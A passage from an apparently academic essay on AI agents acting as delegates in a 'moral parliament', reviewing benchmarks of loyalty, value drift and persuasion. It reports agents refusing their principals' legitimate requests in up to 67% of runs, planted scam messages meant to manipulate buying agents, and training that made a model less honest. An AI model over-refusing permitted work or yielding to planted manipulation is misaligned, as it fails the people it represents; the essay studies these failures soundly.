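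This is not a problem for simulation, which is what Jarrett and colleagues had in mind. A principal who wants to be represented would probably prefer a delegate that applies her standards without repeating her mistakes, but someone then has to decide which of her reactions are mistakes. Jarrett and colleagues say human endorsement is the strongest basis for calling an agent representative.

People seem fairly willing to let an AI agent represent them. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, had 746 people help divide a budget among AI safety priorities. Participants preferred having an agent argue for them over giving their views to a single AI system that decided alone, though most liked speaking for themselves best. But a person can be satisfied with an agent that misrepresented her views, especially if she didn't follow the discussion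 closely.

### Only the evidence she authorised

*Loyal Agents* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines a loyal agent as one that doesn't reveal private facts an opponent could use against its principal and doesn't let an opponent's material distort its decisions. This definition doesn't depend on what the principal would have done in person.

Under their rule for decisions, the correct decision is the option that best fits the principal's requirements and preferences, given only the material she has authorised the agent to rely on. The agent passes if it chooses this option, whatever an opponent adds.

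The benchmark has 10,298 cases covering 42 kinds of situation, and 3,598 of the cases test resistance to manipulation. In one, a user wants renters' insurance for at most $45 a month. The authorised evidence shows that a $38 policy meets all her requirements, so her agent should buy it. Three planted messages (a cashback offer, a scare story and a fake limited discount) push the agent to ask for further checks instead.

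| Model | Correct decisions | After loyalty training | Private information leaked | After loyalty training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.9% | – | 11.3% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.1% | – | 19.3% | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 58.6% | 71.3% | 37.0% | 5.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 53.7% | 65.7% | 57.7% | 19.0% |
| Marin-8B | 51.6% | 80.5% | 56.6% | 13.0% |

Each decision has three options, so guessing would be right about a third of the time. The leakage figures give more weight to more damaging facts.

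During training, another model tried to infer the principal's secrets from each of the agent's replies, and the agent lost reward when that model succeeded. The agent earned the most reward for decisions that were correct and cited authorised evidence. Simply telling a model to think about loyalty first gave uneven results, though it raised Qwen3-4B's share of correct decisions to 73.2%, higher than training did.

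A wrong decision doesn't prove that anyone manipulated the agent. Huang and colleagues point out that the agent might have chosen badly even without the planted messages, and they didn't record what each agent would have done without them. In a sample of 100 decisions by the trained Marin model, 22 were wrong, and in 19 of those it cited genuine evidence. Most of its remaining errors therefore look more like bad inferences than successful manipulation.

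### True evidence from an opponent

Ignoring unauthorised evidence does no harm in this benchmark, because Huang and colleagues designed the planted messages to contain no useful information. But it can do harm in a debate. If Ines has authorised only her own notes and a welfare delegate produces the genuine parish records showing that the graves are empty, her delegate must ignore the records and go on defending the graves. Huang and colleagues say that they measure whether a decision rests on authorised evidence, not whether outside claims are true. Restricting an agent to authorised evidence is sensible when it is buying insurance, but it removes much of the reason for delegates in a parliament to deliberate.

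Ines could reduce the problem by authorising kinds of sources instead of particular documents. For example, she might let her delegate rely on anything in the parish archive, whoever points it out. An opponent could then direct the delegate to a record but couldn't vouch for it. The delegate would still have to look for what the opponent left out, such as the landslide that kept visitors away from the graveyard.

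The rule gives a delegate more room to respond to arguments than to new facts, because it depends on what the authorised evidence supports, which may differ from what the delegate has concluded so far. Suppose a colleague points out that Ines's delegate has voted nine times to build over paupers' graves. Those votes are already in the delegate's own records, so a loyal delegate could admit the inconsistency and start defending the graves. It couldn't give up duties to the dead instead, because the rule takes Ines's preferences as fixed.

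Secrecy is also harder to apply in a parliament. Huang and colleagues separate the facts an agent must disclose to do its job from those an opponent could exploit, but in bargaining the same fact can be both. The other delegates might never propose the small dam unless they know that Ines's side would accept it, and once they know, they can ask for more in return.

### Refusing too much

*Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) introduces PrincipalBench, a set of 75 scenarios in which an agent represents one party while talking to another. The benchmark is designed to catch agents that avoid leaking secrets by refusing every request. In one scenario, the agent is selling a used car for an owner who would secretly accept $12,000.

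Li and Shi test for five ways an agent can fail its principal in front of others: revealing a secret, giving in to pressure, hinting that she is desperate, putting a concession in writing, and mishandling a third party's confidences. They also test whether the agent refuses the principal's reasonable requests, such as summarising her notes.

They ran 13 models on 36 of the scenarios, with three sets of instructions. Nine models failed in fewer than 20% of runs. GLM-4.6 failed in 46%, and GPT-5-mini, GPT-5 and Qwen3.5-27B failed in 54% to 75%.

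| | Leaked a secret | Refused a legitimate request |
|---|---|---|
| The nine best models | 12% | 14% |
| The three worst models | 3% | 67% |

On secrecy alone, the three worst models would have looked like the most loyal.

Li and Shi then wrote seven rules for loyal agents, including one to treat the other party as a stranger whose urgency is a negotiating tactic. The rules helped some of the better models but worsened all three that refused too often. GPT-5-mini, for example, failed in 44% of runs without the rules and 76% with them. The rules also led agents to mistake their principal for the opponent. On requests designed to test this, agents wrongly refused in 9 of 12 runs. Labeling each message with who would read the reply cut this to 3. A parliament could easily add such labels.

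Li and Shi also trained smaller models to follow the rules. Over repeated rounds of training, versions that leaked less refused more often, and none did well on both. They conclude that the trade-off is probably structural, but at least some of it seems to come from how they trained their models. On the same benchmark, Huang and colleagues' trained 4-billion-parameter model leaked in 10.2% of runs and over-refused in 11.1%, compared with 12.0% and 29.6% for Li and Shi's 8-billion-parameter model.

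Loyalty may also conflict with honesty. Li and Shi cite Anthropic's report that training Claude Opus 4.7 in business skills and resistance to hostile agents inadvertently made it less honest. Anthropic dropped that training for Opus 4.8, which was more honest but easier to scam. Huang and colleagues didn't find this side effect when they checked their own models. False or misleading statements appeared in at most 3.1% of the replies they sampled, and were about as common before training as after.

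### Speaking from memory

The agents in PrincipalBench start with a written briefing on what their principal wants, but many delegates would have to work this out themselves. In *Habermolt*, Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) studied this on a public website where AI agents deliberate for their users. An agent interviews its user and keeps notes on her views. On a schedule she sets, it looks through the open debates and joins those where it judges it knows her well enough. It writes an opinion in her name and ranks the consensus statements that agents have proposed. By May 2026, the site had 140 deliberations, 159 agents and 2,404 opinions.

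Low and colleagues measured how similar the opinions within each deliberation were, using a score that is 1 when two texts have the same representation in a language model. Opinions that agents wrote from their general notes scored 0.745 on average, and those they wrote after interviewing the user about the topic scored 0.649. In one debate, 36 of the 54 opinions written from notes began with the words "Technical safety governance is". Opinions from agents that users ran on their own systems scored 0.747, which suggests that the similarity isn't specific to one model. Agents with longer notes didn't write more distinctive opinions.

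Low and colleagues suspect that the opinions reflected the model's own view of a topic instead of the user's. That is plausible, but only 33 of the opinions they compared came from topic interviews, and people who agree to an interview may have more unusual views than those who don't. Similar opinions can also be accurate if the users agree with each other. A better test would be to write two opinions for the same person, one from notes and one after an interview, and ask her which is closer to what she thinks.

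Habermolt users can correct anything their agents write, but they rarely do. Of the 91 users whose agents had submitted an opinion, only 8 ever revised one, even though the site sends a weekly email about something the agent may have got wrong. Some of the others may have been satisfied, but Low and Duys suggest in *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives*, an essay about the project, that people don't bother to check when nothing important depends on the result. A parliament therefore shouldn't treat a principal's silence as endorsement.

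A user's correction on the site doesn't show whether her agent misunderstood her or she changed her mind. Only a misunderstanding would be the agent's failure. Low and colleagues suggest asking users which it was. A correction also affects only what the agent writes afterward, so its earlier opinions in similar debates keep the same mistake unless the user finds and fixes each one.

Even a careful interview can distort the views it is meant to record. In an example from Low and Duys, a parent's agent interviews her about banning social media for under-15s. She leans towards a ban if the agent asks how much she worries about children's mental health online, but against it if the agent asks whether the state should decide what teenagers do online. Asking both questions would give her a better chance to say what she thinks overall.

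### Unfaithful from the start

Even when researchers specify an agent's values directly, the agent may not express them. In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026) gave about 1,200 agents profiles of real respondents to the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs. Each profile placed the agent on two scales, one from traditional to secular values and the other from an emphasis on survival and security to an emphasis on self-expression. The agents then held almost 3,900 conversations on subjects such as water limits for farmers and the cost of university.

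Atif and colleagues used another model to judge which values each agent expressed. They counted an agent as faithful if the values it expressed in its first two conversations matched its profile. They counted it as drifting if its values over all its conversations differed from those in the first two.

| Model | Faithful at the start | Drifted later |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44.2% | 1.9% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 44.6% | 3.9% |
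| Gemma-4-E4B | 32.1% | 6.4% |

These percentages are approximate because it is hard to infer someone's values from a chat about farming, and two of the models are now old. Still, the gap between early failure and later drift is far too large to dismiss. Most of the agents lost their assigned values before anyone had much time to persuade them to change, and they drifted little afterward.

About 20% of the agents began with balanced values on both scales, but by the end that share had fallen to between 7% and 13%, depending on the model. A principal who sees merit in both sides may therefore be harder to represent than one with firm views.

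Agents told to be persuasive were also less faithful. The odds of unfaithfulness were about three times as high for two of the models and five times as high for GPT-4o. Atif and colleagues assigned speaking styles at random, so the instruction is a likely cause. They guess that it encourages a model to use whatever arguments it finds most effective or acceptable, including ones that don't fit its profile. If a parliament instructs its delegates to win, they could fail to represent some of their principals' values.

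Agents seemed more faithful when they had less personal detail. When they received only the values, without age, country or religion, faithfulness rose to 71% for GPT-4o and 68% for Gemini. But this test used only 82 agents. Unlike the full group, they were spread evenly across the possible combinations of values, so part of the improvement may come from that different mix.

### Changing sides without an opponent

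Agents can also change sides later in a debate without anyone influencing them. Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, gave six language models the profiles of Korean citizens and put them in groups of six to debate policy questions. Between 35% and 50% of the agents changed sides over three rounds. The researchers then had the same agents write their turns without seeing what anyone else had written. For five of the six models, the groups ended up split in nearly the same way as they had after debating.

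On most questions, it also made little difference whether a group began evenly divided or all on one side. The agents seem to have returned to a position the model favoured. (Batra and colleagues found much stronger peer influence, but their agents were copies of small models with no assigned views.) If an ancestor delegate changes sides during a debate, that alone is weak evidence that another delegate persuaded it.

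Jang and colleagues reduced this movement by restating an agent's starting position in one line. Far fewer agents changed sides in every model they tested. The effect depended on the agent's own earlier turns, and the movement returned when the researchers hid those turns before asking for the agent's view.

A parliament could use such reminders to protect its delegates, but a reminder can also make a delegate stubborn, because it holds the delegate to its stated position whether or not its principal shares that position. Jang and colleagues built agents from the survey answers of 498 real people, and even these agents failed to reproduce the opinions those people started with. If Ines's delegate misrepresents her in its opening speech, reminding it of that speech will make it keep misrepresenting her, so the reminder should quote Ines instead.

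### Measuring from the principal

The opening speech is equally unreliable as a baseline for detecting value shifts. Suppose Ines rates the importance of graves that nobody visits at 9 out of 10, and three delegates take turns representing her:

| Delegate | Rating in its opening speech | Rating after the debate | Change during the debate | Final distance from Ines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | 0 | 5 |
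| B | 4 | 8 | 4 | 1 |
| C | 9 | 5 | 4 | 4 |

Judging the delegates by how far they moved from the opening speech makes A look perfectly loyal and B and C equally suspect. But A ended up furthest from Ines's own values, and B ended up closest to them. Only C lost values that it once represented.

A parliament could check this by asking Ines some questions in private and having her delegate predict her answers before the debate, after it, and after spending the same time alone. Suppose the delegate gets 80% right before the debate, 60% after it and 65% after time alone. Then 15 of the 20 percentage points lost would come from the model's tendency to drift, and only five from hearing the other delegates. Changing the debating rules would do little for Ines, but a better interview or a reminder in her own words might help a lot.

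The delegate shouldn't see Ines's answers beforehand, or it could simply repeat them. If she has thought about the issue since, she should answer again, so that the delegate isn't marked down for failing to match views she no longer holds. Giving the same questions to the underlying model, with no information about Ines, would also help. If the delegate matches that model's answers more often than hers, it is probably giving the model's default answers instead of representing her. This would take more effort from Ines than most Habermolt users were willing to give, but much less than attending the debates herself.

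## Unequal power to persuade

Suppose the private questions show that most ancestor delegates moved towards the welfare side because of what they heard, while hardly any welfare delegates moved. The welfare side may have had the better case, but it may also have had better speakers, spoken first, or refused to listen.

Rhetorical power is the ability to persuade others more than the merits of one's case can explain. The reservoir parliament can't measure those merits directly, because its members disagree about whether the dead have claims on the living. But it can have different speakers present the same case. If an argument converts 12 delegates when one speaker makes it and four when another does, the choice of speaker accounts for eight conversions. The comparison doesn't show which audience judged the argument correctly, since the first speaker may have impressed delegates with style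 or the second may have been hard to hear.

| Source of rhetorical power | Example from the reservoir debate |
|---|---|
| Skill | A delegate finds an example that makes a dull point about pipes memorable |
| Knowledge | It has read every report on the valley, so nobody dares to question its figures |
| Confidence | It states a guess about water prices as firmly as a measurement |
| Status | The others defer to it because a famous university appointed it |
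| Speaking order | It speaks first, and everyone else answers its question instead of raising their own |
| Resistance to being moved | It never changes its mind, so any agreement has to be on its terms |

Knowledge gives a delegate rhetorical power only if the other delegates start to trust it on matters its reading doesn't cover, such as what the living owe the dead. The structure of a moral theory may also give its delegates an advantage, even if they are no more skilled than the others.

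### Knowing that one is the better speaker

A delegate can be more persuasive than others without manipulating anyone. On most accounts, manipulation involves a fault in the speaker's conduct, such as misleading people, not caring whether a method reveals reasons, or wearing listeners down. A delegate that speaks well and argues sincerely may do none of these. Other principals can still lose seats to it, much as someone can lose a lawsuit because the opponent has a better lawyer. Their complaint is about the mismatch in persuasive power, which the delegate didn't create.

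One might reply that a delegate becomes a manipulator once it knows about its advantage and relies on it. But this covers very different behaviour:

- **The orator** knows it is the best speaker in the chamber. It presents an argument it believes in as well as it can, and expects to win partly because of its delivery.
- **The bluffer** has noticed a hole in its own argument about water prices. It goes ahead because no opponent is quick enough to find the hole.
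- **The whisperer** believes its argument, but makes it only in private to the two ancestor delegates who are worst at arguing, so that nobody will answer it.

Calling the orator a manipulator seems wrong. It could avoid the charge only by speaking badly, which would make its argument harder to understand and let down its own principals. The bluffer is a manipulator on Noggle's account, because it wants the others to accept an argument it knows is faulty, and on Klenk's, because it doesn't care whether the argument reveals a reason. The whisperer is harder to classify because it is sincere. But it chose its listeners for their weakness, which does nothing to help them see reasons, and it kept them from hearing a reply.

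A better test is whether the delegate would do the same if an equally skilled opponent were there to answer. The orator would, but the bluffer and the whisperer wouldn't. The claim is therefore too broad. Relying on an advantage is manipulative when the delegate needs it to get a bad argument accepted or to keep a good reply from being heard. A rule based on this test would still let the orator win over half the chamber.

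### Whose speech counts as reasonable?

Democratic theorists have long argued about whether debate can be fair when some people are much better at it. Jürgen Habermas held that only the "unforced force of the better argument" should prevail in an ideal debate. *Democracy and the Real Speech Situation* (Estlund, 2006) describes this ideal as a discussion in which everyone affected, or a proxy, has an equal say, and differences in wealth and power don't skew the result. Estlund also thinks it undesirable for an idea to gain influence because its proponent is powerful or rhetorically skilled.

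Critics doubt that real meetings can come close to this. Nancy Fraser argued that people can't set aside social inequality by agreeing to talk as if they were equals. Iris Marion Young argued that the usual standards of good debate are biased because they favour assertive speech over tentative speech and formal argument over stories. In "Against Deliberation" (1997), Lynn Sanders pointed to juries, where the more advantaged members talk more and those who talk more have more influence. As Scudder (2015) explains, Young and Sanders both thought that permitting only rational argument undermines the neutrality deliberation is supposed to have.

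The objection matters for a moral parliament even if its delegates are AI agents with no gender or social class. People who honour their ancestors may explain what they owe the dead by telling stories about particular people. If the chair treats each story as a digression and asks for the general principle behind it, the delegates who represent these people have to argue in a form that suits their opponents better.

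Young's solution was to let greeting, rhetoric and storytelling count alongside argument. *Can We Talk It Out* notes that a more inclusive idea of deliberation now has considerable support. In the reservoir parliament, this approach would make room for the woman who rows out to drop flowers over her grandmother's grave. But it would also reward good storytellers, and delegates may be as unequal at storytelling as at logic.

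According to *Democracy and Justice* (2001), James Bohman wanted theorists to address unequal abilities directly. Running all AI delegates on the same model could be a start. The delegates would then be about equally fluent, though the model might still argue for some values better than others.

Estlund instead uses the ideal to identify what has gone wrong in a real debate, not as a model for all public life. Strict norms everywhere would rule out, for example, a film-maker who changes millions of minds by appealing to their feelings. He also argues that some duties depend on what others do. People have a duty not to interrupt in an orderly discussion, but they may lose that duty once everyone else is interrupting.

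Estlund would keep the strict norms for formal meetings, presumably including a moral parliament, as long as most members follow them. His approach works best against people who use their power to break the rules. It protects much less against an orator who follows the rules, and permission to interrupt does little to help a poor speaker.

*Inequality is Always in the Room* (Lupia and Norton, 2017) argues that deliberation can increase inequalities of power even when its procedures seem equal. Whether it usually does is partly a factual question.

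### Juries and deliberative polls

The evidence from juries mostly supports the critics. *Deliberation & the Challenge of Inequality* (Siu, 2017) reviews studies, many of mock juries, in which men took part more than women, and educated jurors more than less educated ones. The foreperson was almost always a man, and usually had more education and a higher income than the others. Educated jurors also discussed the facts more often but contributed only slightly more facts, which is roughly what one would expect if their influence came partly from rhetorical power. However, these studies are correlational, so jurors who talk a lot may be influential because they understand the case. Some of the studies also date from the 1950s.

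Siu then tests the critics' claims on deliberative polls. In a deliberative poll, organisers recruit a roughly representative sample of the public, send everyone balanced briefing materials, and survey their opinions before and after they talk in small groups and question experts. Siu analysed five American polls held between 2002 and 2005, with 1,474 participants in 99 groups. For each group, she checked whether opinions had moved towards or away from those of its more advantaged members. If advantage made no difference, about half the groups should have moved in each direction.

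| Advantaged members | Groups that moved towards their view, on average | Lowest and highest poll |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 51.5% | 43.8%, 55.8% |
| College graduates | 54.2% | 44.8%, 71.4% |
| People with incomes of $60,000 or more | 52.6% | 47.9%, 61.7% |
| White participants | 48.4% | 43.8%, 56.3% |

Advantaged participants also did not consistently talk more. Men and women spoke for similar lengths of time. In the poll on health care and education, nonwhite participants averaged 20 minutes each and white participants 13. Siu also weighted each person's initial opinion by how much they spoke, and checked whether participants moved towards their group's weighted average. She found no significant effect.

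These results are good evidence against the idea that privileged people always dominate a discussion, but they don't rule out other kinds of unequal influence. Siu counted only the direction in which each group moved, so a large shift towards the graduates and a tiny shift away from them would cancel out. The analysis of talking and influence used only two of the polls, because the other transcripts didn't identify the speakers. Persuasive people may also be spread across all these categories, in which case comparing men with women or rich with poor wouldn't reveal them.

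Speaking time may also be a poor measure of power. Siu found that groups with more college graduates gave fewer reasons for their opinions. She suggests that people with status may feel less need to justify themselves, and notes that the most powerful person in a meeting often speaks least.

The setting probably explains much of the contrast with juries. Moderators in Siu's polls encouraged everybody to speak and kept the tone courteous, and the briefing materials gave participants arguments they might not have thought of themselves. Deliberative polls also don't require a group to reach a decision, whereas a jury usually has to agree. Like a jury, a moral parliament has to reach a decision, and its delegates start with positions to defend.

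An experiment by Christopher Karpowitz, Tali Mendelberg and Lee Shaker (2012) supports the idea that the rules matter. They varied the number of women in 94 five-person groups and had each group decide either unanimously or by majority. Women generally had less voice and authority than men, but the gap disappeared when there were few women under the unanimity rule or many under majority rule. Unanimity probably helps a small minority because the others can't outvote it.

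People also seem to respond to the quality of arguments. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) links opinion change after deliberation to participants selectively adopting well-reasoned arguments, although the association differed between measures of quality. That is encouraging, but the people who tend to give good arguments may also be persuasive for other reasons, and an association can't separate these effects.

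### Titles and temperaments

With AI agents, researchers can change how a speaker is described without changing the message. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (Bajaj and Tiganj, 2026) tested four language models on 300 yes-or-no questions from each of three sets. Some prompts added that a group of friends, experts or other language models had all given a particular answer. They included no reasons for the answer, which was equally likely to be right or wrong. The table shows how often the models gave the wrong answer when a group of nine had given it.

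| Type of question | Nine experts | Nine language models |
|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 36.5% | 16.0% |
| Multi-step reasoning | 39.0% | 15.5% |
| Moral judgement | 63.9% | 38.7% |

The models would have got some of these questions wrong anyway, especially the moral ones, but that can't explain the 20 to 25 percentage point gaps between the columns. Friends had about as much influence as other language models.

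In a second experiment, models received opposite answers from one person and one other language model. When this led a model to change its own answer to a moral question, its new answer matched the person's 81% of the time if the prompt called the person an expert, and 28% if the prompt called them a friend.

Batra and colleagues found a much weaker effect in two of their three models when they labelled a peer as a professor. Their agents could read the peer's reasoning, while Bajaj and Tiganj's models saw only answers, so a title may matter most when listeners have little other information. A parliament that introduces one delegate as a professor of ethics and another as a villager could therefore give the professor extra influence before either has presented an argument.

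A delegate's assigned personality also matters. Liu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Socratic Debates*, gave four language models 500 invented personas, which varied in age, gender, country, class, politics and personality. Pairs that disagreed about who was to blame in a relationship dilemma then debated it for up to five rounds. The study used 131 dilemmas that had divided human judges.

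They measured how often a pair reached agreement and, when it did, how often each agent ended up with its original answer. Politics and personality had the largest effects. Personas high in openness or agreeableness reached agreement more often. When agreement did occur, personas low in openness, agreeableness or extraversion were more likely to have kept their original answer. (Three of the models gave similar results, but Qwen3-235B differed in notable ways.)

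Liu and colleagues describe the liberal and open-minded personas as more persuasive, partly because they reached agreement more often. But an agent can reach agreement by giving in. Whose answer the pair agreed on matters more to a principal, and by that measure a disagreeable delegate may do better. That measure doesn't distinguish between persuading an opponent and outlasting it.

### A thousand everyday dilemmas

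Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, had the same models debate under different rules. They chose the 1,000 posts that had most divided commenters on the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole", where people describe a conflict and ask strangers who was in the wrong. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash had to blame the post's author, the other people, everyone or no one, or ask for more information.

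In the parallel version, two models each gave a verdict and an explanation without seeing the other's. If they disagreed, each read the other's response and answered again, for up to four rounds. Many pairs agreed immediately, so the last column estimates how often each model changed its verdict when the two disagreed.

| Debate | Model | Changed its first verdict, all dilemmas | Changed it after an initial disagreement |
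|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and Claude | GPT-4.1 | 3.1% | 9% |
| | Claude | 28.2% | 83% |
| GPT-4.1 and Gemini | GPT-4.1 | 0.6% | 1% |
| | Gemini | 41.2% | 89% |
| Claude and Gemini | Claude | 34.1% | About 70% |
| | Gemini | 33.3% | About 70% |

Claude and Gemini changed their verdicts in most of their disagreements with each other, and somewhat more often in disagreements with GPT-4.1. They may have given way to almost anyone, so GPT-4.1 may be a less skilled debater than it looks. They may have changed more often against GPT-4.1 because it argued better, or because it kept disagreeing, which gave them more rounds in which to give in.

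A simple calculation shows how far stubbornness alone can take a delegate. Suppose a welfare delegate and an ancestor delegate disagree, and in each round chance picks one of them to reconsider. The welfare delegate gives way with probability a when it is picked, and the ancestor delegate with probability b. They stop once they agree. The chance that they settle on the welfare delegate's position is

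b / (a + b)

If a is 2% and b is 30%, this comes to about 94%. The calculation doesn't depend on the quality of their arguments. The apparent winner of a debate may therefore be the party that is hardest to persuade, and a principal who saw only the results could mistake its stubbornness for skill at persuasion.

### When the models took turns

In the other version, the models answered one after another, so the second could read the first one's verdict before giving its own. GPT-4.1 now behaved very differently. When Claude and GPT-4.1 answered in parallel, 66% of their debates ended in agreement within one round. That rose to nearly 90% when Claude went first and fell to about 40% when GPT-4.1 went first. GPT-4.1 seems to have followed Claude's lead, while Claude may even have become more likely to disagree after reading GPT-4.1's verdict.

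Sachdeva and van Nuenen explain the reversal with two measures. Inertia is a model's tendency to repeat its own last verdict, and conformity is its tendency to choose verdicts that others have already given. They estimate both by giving each possible verdict a score:

score = baseline + α × own + γ₁ × earlier + γ₂ × current

The baseline reflects the facts of the dilemma and the model's general preference for that verdict. "Own" is 1 if the model gave this verdict in the previous round and 0 otherwise. "Earlier" counts how often the verdict came up in previous rounds, and "current" counts how many models have already given it this round. A higher score makes a verdict more likely. The table shows α, γ₁ and γ₂ as multipliers on the odds of choosing a verdict.

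| Factor | GPT-4.1 | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own last verdict (inertia) | 8.3 | 4.4 | 2.8 |
| Each matching verdict in earlier rounds | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Each matching verdict in the current round | 9.2 | 1.0 | 5.2 |

In a parallel debate, GPT-4.1 gives its first verdict before seeing any other, and afterwards its own verdict influences it far more than its opponent's does. When it answers second, it has no earlier verdict to repeat, and reading its opponent's verdict multiplies by nine the odds that it gives the same one. The same model can therefore be the hardest to persuade or the easiest, depending on whether it has to give a verdict before reading its opponent's.

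Order also mattered when all three models debated. With GPT-4.1 first and Claude last, GPT-4.1 steered more than 70% of the dilemmas towards clearing the author of blame, the verdict it favoured. This effect disappeared when Claude went second.

### Adopting the winner's values

Sachdeva and van Nuenen also looked for changes in the values behind the verdicts. Another model labelled each explanation with up to five of 48 values, such as personal autonomy or empathy. When two models in a parallel debate first disagreed but later agreed, the overlap between their values rose by 30% to 60%, compared with only 6% to 17% when they never agreed.

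The researchers call a value "inherited" if a model used it after changing its verdict and only its opponent had used it in the first round. Claude and Gemini often inherited GPT-4.1's emphasis on autonomy and personal boundaries. GPT-4.1 most often inherited empathy and understanding, but it did not inherit any value from Gemini to a statistically significant degree.

Inherited values would matter most to a principal if they lasted into the next debate. However, a model that switches to "the author did nothing wrong" has to justify its new verdict, and the author's right to set boundaries is an obvious justification. The new value may therefore appear in the model's explanation without having caused the change. One could test this by giving the model an unrelated dilemma afterwards and checking whether it still relied on the new value.

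### Stubborn in any order

The three main models date from early 2025, and Sachdeva and van Nuenen call them outdated. Newer models often reason at length before answering, so their revision rates could be quite different. The debaters also had no side to defend. When told to prioritize convincing their opponent, the debaters changed their verdicts less often and reached agreement less often.

The pattern doesn't hold for every model. DeepSeek-V3.2 had even more inertia than GPT-4.1, but taking turns didn't make it compliant. Reading another model's verdict in the same round roughly halved its odds of choosing that verdict. A model that changes its verdict easily won't necessarily reach agreement. The small model Llama 3.1 8B changed its verdict more often than any other model and also failed most often to reach agreement.

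A parliament with AI delegates could look for such effects by rerunning a debate with the speakers in a different order. If the result keeps changing with the order, something besides the merits of the two cases is affecting it. If the same side wins every time, it may have the better case, or its delegate may, like DeepSeek, be hard to persuade in any order.

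## Why systematic moral theories may win arguments

Swapping the speakers or changing their order can't remove an advantage that comes from the view they are defending. Some moral views may simply be easier to argue for. A systematic moral theory derives its verdicts from a few general principles, as utilitarianism does, and the case for thinking that such theories do unusually well in debate has three premises:

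1. Someone who holds a systematic theory can give a reason for a verdict in any case, including cases nobody has considered before.
2. Debate rewards reasons that people can state and apply to other cases.
3. People with traditional, religious, role-based or case-by-case moralities hold much of what they know in practice and judgement, and often can't put it into words.

If all three are true, debate favours systematic theories whether or not they are right. A moral parliament would drift towards them over many debates, even if every delegate were honest and equally skilled.

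### Three principles and a graveyard

Suppose a welfare delegate asks an ancestor delegate whether it accepts three principles:

- An act can wrong someone only if it makes her life go worse.
- Nothing that happens now can make a dead person's life go worse.
- Someone has a claim against an act only if the act would wrong her.

The ancestor delegate considers them one at a time and accepts each. The second sounds like what its principals tell grieving children, that Grandmother can't feel the cold. The welfare delegate then points out that, if all three are true, the dead have no claim against the flooding. The ancestor delegate has said all week that they do, and it can't say which principle is wrong.

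The contradiction shows only that at least one of the four statements is false. Suppose the ancestor delegate was 90% confident in each. Its doubts then add up to 40%, but they must add up to at least 100% because the statements can't all be true. The delegate can divide the additional 60 points among the four in any way. If it divides them evenly, its confidence in each falls to 75%, and it still thinks the dead probably have a claim. Its confidence that they do falls to 30% only if it puts all the extra doubt on the statement about graves. The welfare delegate's argument gives no reason to do that, but next to three short general principles, the statement about graves can easily seem like the one to reject.

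The ancestor delegate could reply that its principals would never break a promise to a dying woman just because she wouldn't find out. They think breaking it would wrong her, so they must reject one of the first two principles. But they have never had to describe this as an exception to anything, and their delegate doesn't see that deathbed promises bear on reservoirs until after the vote.

### The cook and the cookery book

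In "Rationalism in Politics" (1947), Michael Oakeshott distinguished technical knowledge, which people can write down as rules, from practical knowledge, which exists only in use. A cookbook contains technical knowledge, but a good cook also has practical knowledge, learned by working beside other cooks. In "The Tower of Babel" (1948), he compared one kind of morality to a native language, which people speak well without being able to state its grammar. He thought people who consciously apply moral ideals are better at defending their morality but often less sure how to act.

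Bernard Williams argued in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985) that members of a traditional society can have ethical knowledge when they use the concepts they grew up with, and that reflection can destroy that knowledge. If he was right, a delegate that stops calling things desecration because it can't define the word may have lost knowledge instead of correcting a mistake.

However, many traditions are very articulate. Jewish, Islamic and Catholic legal scholars have centuries of written argument to draw on, and a rabbi asked about moving a grave can cite precedents. Case-by-case reasoners can also argue by analogy, as judges do. The third premise is therefore too broad if it covers every traditional morality. These delegates have a narrower problem, because a precedent persuades only people who accept its source. A welfare delegate doesn't care what a burial court decided in 1740,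 but almost anyone can see the appeal of a principle against making lives worse.

### Is system a sign of truth?

Defenders of moral theory can accept that systematic views win arguments and reply that these views deserve to win. Henry Sidgwick argued in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) that the rules of common-sense morality are vague and sometimes conflict, and that the utilitarian principle can explain them and settle the conflicts. In science, a simple theory that explains many observations is usually more credible than a list of the observations. Martha Nussbaum, in "Why Practice Needs Ethical Theory" (2000), defended theory partly as a way to criticise ordinary practice, which is often bad.

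Williams thought the comparison with science failed. Scientists may come to agree because of how the world is, but he saw no similar explanation for agreement in ethics, and no reason to expect ethical thought to reduce to a few ideas. Systematic theories also contradict each other, as utilitarianism and Kantianism do, so being systematic is weak evidence that a theory is true. It may still be some reason to prefer a theory to a view whose holders can't say why they treat similar cases differently.

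An inarticulate view may also be a prejudice. Mercier and Sperber, in *Reasoning about Moral and Political Topics*, a chapter of their book *The Enigma of Reason* (2017), describe how British abolitionists confronted Christians proud of English liberty with their country's slave trade. William Wilberforce used an opponent's own premises. Edward Long, whose history of Jamaica the slavers relied on, had written that enslaved people who did the lightest work had the most children. Wilberforce replied that less brutal owners would therefore have no need to import anyone. This is much the same method as the welfare delegate's three principles, and here it helped to end a great evil. (It took more than consistency. Mercier and Sperber also credit the mass of evidence that Thomas Clarkson collected.)

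Being articulate doesn't make people right. Thomas Jefferson wrote that all men are created equal, but he kept nearly two hundred slaves and wrote pages arguing that he couldn't free them at once. Mercier and Sperber think his brilliance helped him find excuses.

### Principles as targets

Anyone who states a principle also gives opponents something to attack. If welfare delegates say that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total happiness, an ancestor delegate can ask them to compare two cities. One has 10,000 people with a happiness of 100 each, for a total of one million. The other has two million people whose lives are barely worth living, with a happiness of 1 each, for a total of two million. The principle implies that the second city is better, which is a version of what Derek Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion.

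The ancestor delegate could also accuse the welfare side of fanaticism, which here means letting tiny chances of enormous benefits decide everything. A one-in-a-million chance of saving a trillion lives is worth a million lives on average, so someone who maximises expected lives saved would take that chance over saving 900,000 people for certain.

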